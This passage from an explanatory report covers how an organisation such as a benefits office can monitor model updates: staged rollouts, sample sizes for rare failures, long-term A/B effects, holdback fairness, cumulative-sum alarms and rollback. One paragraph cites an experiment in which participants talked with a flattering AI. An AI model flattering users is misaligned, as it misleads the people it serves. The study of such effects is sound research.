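An A/B test that reported only the overall success rate would favour the old model, even though the new one is at least as good at every kind of task, while a test on identical requests would favour the new one. Li shows that the two methods must agree if the new model's lead on identical requests is large enough compared with the shift in what people ask and how much the new model's performance varies across tasks. This result is theoretical, but in practice an organisation can avoid the problem by reporting success separately for each kind of task, along with how often people attempt it.

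### Releasing in stages

A staged rollout shows how people respond, but each stage has to last long enough for the effect being checked to appear. A stage that covers 1% of the office's claims for a week includes about 90 claims. If a failure affects one claim in 1,000, there is only a 9% chance that it appears among those 90. Covering 10% of claims for a month includes 4,000 claims and raises the chance to 98%.

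Overload is also harder to see in the early stages of a release. In the earlier example of decision letters, the full release raised the supervisor's work from 100 letters a week to 209. With a tenth of the caseworkers on the new model, she would get about 11 extra letters a week, or less than four hours' work. She might handle those easily and still be unable to cope at full release. Before each stage, the office should calculate the workload at full release.

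Longer stages limit the damage from a bad change, but they delay the benefit of a good one and make engineers maintain two versions for longer. The office could keep the early stages short, to catch faults that appear within hours, then hold at 50% for longer to look for slower ones.

### How many cases a rare failure requires

If a failure strikes each case independently with probability *p*, the number of cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

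*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*.

| How often the failure occurs | Cases to check | Staff time at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 | 299 | about 150 hours |
| Once in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 1,500 hours |
| Once in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 15,000 hours |

Reviewers have to check these cases, because a failure counts as a sighting only if someone recognises it. If reviewers recognise only three-quarters of the failures, the number in the last row rises to about 40,000 cases, which is a full month of the office's claims.

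Seeing the failure once doesn't show that the update made it more common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the office would need about 235,000 checked cases on each version. It receives 480,000 claims a year, so it would have to split nearly a full year's claims between the two versions and fully review each one.

A small A/B test can easily miss rare harm. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week test of a changed AI assistant with about 6,700 users in each group. That was enough to detect a 2.6-percentage-point increase in the share of users who came back after a week. But a failure that affects one user in 10,000 over three weeks would have had a 51% chance of affecting nobody in a group that size. Even if every user in the group had been checked and none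 had suffered a failure, the true rate could still have been about one in 2,200. In a service with ten million users, that would be about 4,500 people.

The same limit applies to a less rare problem in the test. The measure of how often the assistant caused a problem rose by about a third, from 0.34 to 0.45. With a p-value of 0.27, this could easily be chance, but the test can't rule out a real increase.

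The office can learn more from the same number of checks by choosing the kinds of claim where a failure is likely. Suppose a failure affects one claim in 10,000 overall but occurs only in claims with a foreign pension, which make up 3% of the total. The rate among those claims is one in 300, so about 900 checks would probably find at least one failure. This works only if the office guesses the right kind of claim, and recording caseworkers' objections can help it do so. The office still needs a way for staff and claimants to report failures that nobody anticipated.

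### How long to keep watching

Online platforms have long used short tests to judge permanent changes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Tests typically last between three days and three months. The participants largely agreed that an effect rarely changes from good to bad, or the reverse, after the test ends. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

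That is reassuring about any single change, but it still implies that the decision would differ in about ten of every 200 tests, and many appeals take longer than two months. The platforms also measured mainly activity and income, which can rise while users are worse off. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine that returns worse results, which makes people search more at first and later abandon it.

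Sigerson and colleagues list changes to quality as one of the exceptions. Facebook left a random group of users with fewer of the ranking rules that demote poor content such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, and a company that decided then would have dropped the change, but after three months watch time was higher than in the comparison group.

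In recent trials of AI products, effects changed size within weeks. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports an 18-day experiment that gave a language model a more personal manner. The gain in time spent fell from 9.3% in the first six days to 2.6% in the last six, while the gain in the variety of users' requests grew from 4.6% to 51.9%. At the first session in *Tailored to you* (2026), people were less willing to take advice from two personalised chatbots than from an ordinary one. One of the two later caught up, though the statistical evidence was borderline.

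*Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) reports a slower decline in a longer trial, which followed 8.8 million inactive customers of a delivery company for 11 months. AI agents chose the marketing messages for 90% of them, and the other 10% kept getting the company's usual messages. Marketers supplied and refined the material for the first four months, and the agents worked from a fixed library for the next seven.

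| Increase over the usual messages | First four months | Last seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which customers opened the app from a notification | 65.3% | 57% |
| Days with any positive engagement | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Days with a purchase or similar result | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The last figure has a margin of error of 0.27 points, so the effect on purchases may have disappeared. The gains rose in the first phase, levelled off, and declined towards the end. A four-month trial would have shown only the rise. Jeunen and colleagues, who work for the company that supplies the agents, attribute the difference between the phases to the loss of human attention. Customers might have tired of the messages anyway, and the trial had no group with continued human involvement to test that.

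The holdback group matters more than the length of the trial, because in a before-and-after comparison the arrival of new users can look like a change in habits. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that individual users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot changed little over time. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large, mainly because later users differed from earlier ones. The benefits office should therefore follow the same caseworkers where it can.

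Some late effects never appear in the system's records. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment that assigned 1,400 adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers surveyed all the participants about matters that conversation logs could not have shown, such as how well other people understood them.

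### When a holdback group is unfair

A holdback group costs money to maintain and leaves some people with a possibly worse version. The benefits office can estimate that harm in advance. In the change record described earlier, 5% of claims stayed on the old sorter for six and a half months, including about 1,000 fast-track claims a month. If the new sorter lowers the rate of wrong decisions on those fast-track claims by 0.4 percentage points, the holdback causes about four extra wrong decisions a month, or 26 in total.

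The holdback might still leave the office unsure how large the improvement is. Even if the office learned the true outcome of every claim, its estimate of the 0.4-point improvement would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.8 points. A larger holdback would narrow that interval but expose more people to the old sorter's errors.

Withholding a change is easiest to defend when nobody yet knows which version is better and mistakes are reversible. It becomes unethical when the office already has strong evidence that the change prevents serious harm. A fix for a bug that wrongly stops people's benefits should go to everyone at once. Withholding is much easier to defend in the marketing trial, because customers lose little by getting the usual messages.

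For cases in between, the office can set a date and a level of evidence at which the holdback ends. It can review the holdback claims more fully to give people on the old version extra protection. It must then record the sorter's errors before anyone corrects them. It can also randomise the order in which regional offices receive the change. Every office gets the change eventually, and those still waiting serve as a comparison.

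### Separating new habits from the new version

A long A/B test mixes the direct effect of a new version with the effect of users changing their behaviour over time. For example, caseworkers may catch fewer errors because the new version's errors are harder to see, or because months of good results have made them less careful. Google engineers developed a way to separate such effects while studying whether people learn to ignore advertisements.

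Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe two designs in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. The simpler one gives both groups the same version for a period after the test. Any difference that remains between the groups must come from what people experienced during the test. However, the result arrives only at the end, often after several months.

The second design gives results throughout the experiment. One group uses the new version continuously. Each day, the experimenters also pick a fresh random group from people who normally use the old version and give them the new one for that day only. Both groups use the new version that day and differ only in how long they have used it.

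In an invented version for the benefits office, the results after three months might look like this.

| Caseworkers | Share of planted errors they catch |
|---|---|
| Using the old version | 70% |
| Using the new version for one day | 64% |
| Using the new version for three months | 52% |

The total fall is 18 points. Six of them appear on the first day, so they come from the new version's errors or its unfamiliarity. The other 12 develop with use. Retraining the sorter might help with the first six, but addressing the other 12 requires practice without the sorter or a different way of checking.

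Hohnhold and colleagues found that Google users' willingness to click on advertisements moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen. The researchers usually ran each treatment for about three months. The results led Google to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The researchers identified users by their browser cookies. They thought it unlikely that the method was merely picking up oddities of long-lived cookies, partly because these would not explain why the quality of the advertisements predicted the effect.

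Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) say in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the method can also measure learning outside advertising. However, Google had huge numbers of clicks to count, while an office with 50 caseworkers might need months to collect enough planted errors. Pedersen and colleagues applied a related idea in their Norwegian colonoscopy trial by taking the AI away from doctors and comparing the results with those from before it was introduced. The two trials of the AI persona and the marketing agents used a simpler method, comparing people with and without the change over successive periods.

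*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) extends earlier methods to account for users who leave. It combines results from users who joined a test on different days, which made its estimates of learning about twice as precise as those from Google's daily comparison. In a simulation of a streaming service that adds advertisements, clicks per user rose at first and then returned almost to normal, but total clicks fell because more users left.

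The simulation assumed that the advertisements drove people away, so it can't show how often that happens. The benefits office could still have the same problem. If a confusing new letter makes some claimants give up, an average over those who finish their claims will leave out the people the letter harmed.

### An alarm for small, lasting changes

The change record called for a rollback if more than 6% of fast-track claims in a monthly sample were wrong. A lasting rise from 4% to 5% would probably never trigger that rule. A cumulative-sum alarm adds up small excesses from week to week:

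*C*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *C*<sub>t−1</sub> + *x*<sub>t</sub> − μ − *k*).

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is this week's error rate and μ is the normal rate. The allowance *k* is an excess small enough to ignore. The office adds each week's remaining excess to the running total *C* and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. The alarm sounds when *C* reaches a chosen level, *h*.

Suppose the office fully reviews 250 randomly chosen fast-track claims a week, which takes 125 hours. The normal error rate is 4%, the allowance is 0.5 points and the alarm level is 3. In week 3, the true error rate rises to 5%.

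| Week | Error rate in the sample | Error rate minus 4.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.6% | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.8% | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 5.2% | +0.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5.6% | +1.1 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 4.8% | +0.3 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 5.2% | +0.7 | 3.1 |

The alarm sounds in week 7, although no single week exceeded 6%. Lowering the alarm level to 1.5 would have triggered it in week 5, but would also cause more false alarms. The approximate averages for this set-up are as follows.

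| Alarm level | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect a rise from 4% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 35 | 6 |
| 5 | 145 | 10 |

If the office learns of errors only through appeals, it has to add the months of waiting to the last column.

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) applied this kind of alarm to gaps between groups of patients. The researchers used artificial data for 16 medical conditions, with three simulated populations for each, or 48 runs in all. After every 1,200 patients, the alarm measured the gap in error rates between people with private insurance and people who had no insurance or were on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. From the twentieth measurement on, the researchers made the model miss more of the sick patients in the uninsured and Medicaid group.

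They set the alarm level at four, six or eight times the normal variation in the gap.

| Alarm level | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Readings between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 41 of 48 | 1.5 readings | 59 | 10 |
| 6 times | 40 of 48 | 2.5 readings | 27 | 21 |
| 8 times | 38 of 48 | 2.9 readings | 11 | 52 |

At the middle level, the model therefore assessed about 3,000 patients between the start of the fault and the average alarm. The true number is higher because the average leaves out the eight changes that the alarm missed.

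At the middle alarm level, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. An alarm level that suits one hospital may therefore work badly at another. The normal rate is also hard to establish. Roy and colleagues estimated it from eight readings. Eight weeks at the benefits office would give 2,000 claims, and an estimate of the 4% error rate based on them could easily be wrong by 0.4 percentage points, nearly the whole allowance.

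Roy and colleagues say their results do not establish clinical validity, and they recommend no default setting. They advise first choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms, then setting the alarm using data from the population where it will be used. An organisation that changes its system every few weeks may never have a stable period long enough to do this well.

### Rollback, repair or acceptance

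An alarm can have causes other than the latest version of the model. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that flags patients at risk of suicidal behaviour. At first, about one in 19 flagged patients had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide within 30 days. In February 2021 the figure abruptly fell to one in 136. The hospital had begun using the model on a much broader group of patients, and the figure for the original group was still about one in 22. Restoring an older model would not have solved the problem, but the hospital could narrow the group again or decide that the extra screening was worthwhile.

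If the new version is the cause, rollback is usually quick, but the old version has its own faults and people may have adapted to the new one. In Li's example, users of the new model had shifted to making 80 hard requests and 10 routine ones. If the company restored the old model and their requests stayed the same, the success rate would fall from 72% to 37%. Similarly, caseworkers who have stopped checking a kind of claim that the new sorter handles well would miss the old sorter's errors on those claims.

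Switching a system off while engineers investigate can also do harm. Roy and colleagues cite research that linked each hour's delay in effective treatment for septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with a fall in survival of roughly 7.6%. A hospital that turned off a faulty sepsis warning would need staff to watch for the patients the warning used to flag.

The first step is to contain the harm, as the benefits office did when it sent all foreign-pension claims to full review. That review may be enough until a repair is ready.

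If the errors are too scattered for that, the office can compare the cost of waiting with the cost of switching. Rollback is better when

(monthly harm from the new version − monthly harm from the old version) × months until repair > one-off harm from switching.

Suppose the new sorter causes 60 more wrong decisions a month than the old one. If the office rolled back, caseworkers would make about 100 extra mistakes while adjusting to the old sorter and later to the repaired one. If the repair takes three months, keeping the new sorter until then would cause 180 extra wrong decisions, so the office should roll back. If the repair takes one month, keeping it would cause 60, so the office should keep it. The office should count a wrongful refusal that leaves someone without rent money more heavily than a small overpayment, and allow for uncertainty in the monthly error figure, the number of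 adjustment mistakes and the repair time.

The office can reasonably accept the harm when the new version does less harm overall than the old one and no affordable repair exists. It should still protect the people who are worse off, for example by checking their claims more thoroughly. It should also set a date to reconsider, because a better repair may become available.

If a version is deleting people's files or stopping payments they depend on, the office should stop it immediately, before doing this calculation. A rollback is also a production change, so it needs its own change record, a warning to caseworkers about the old version's weak points, and another round of planted errors a month later.
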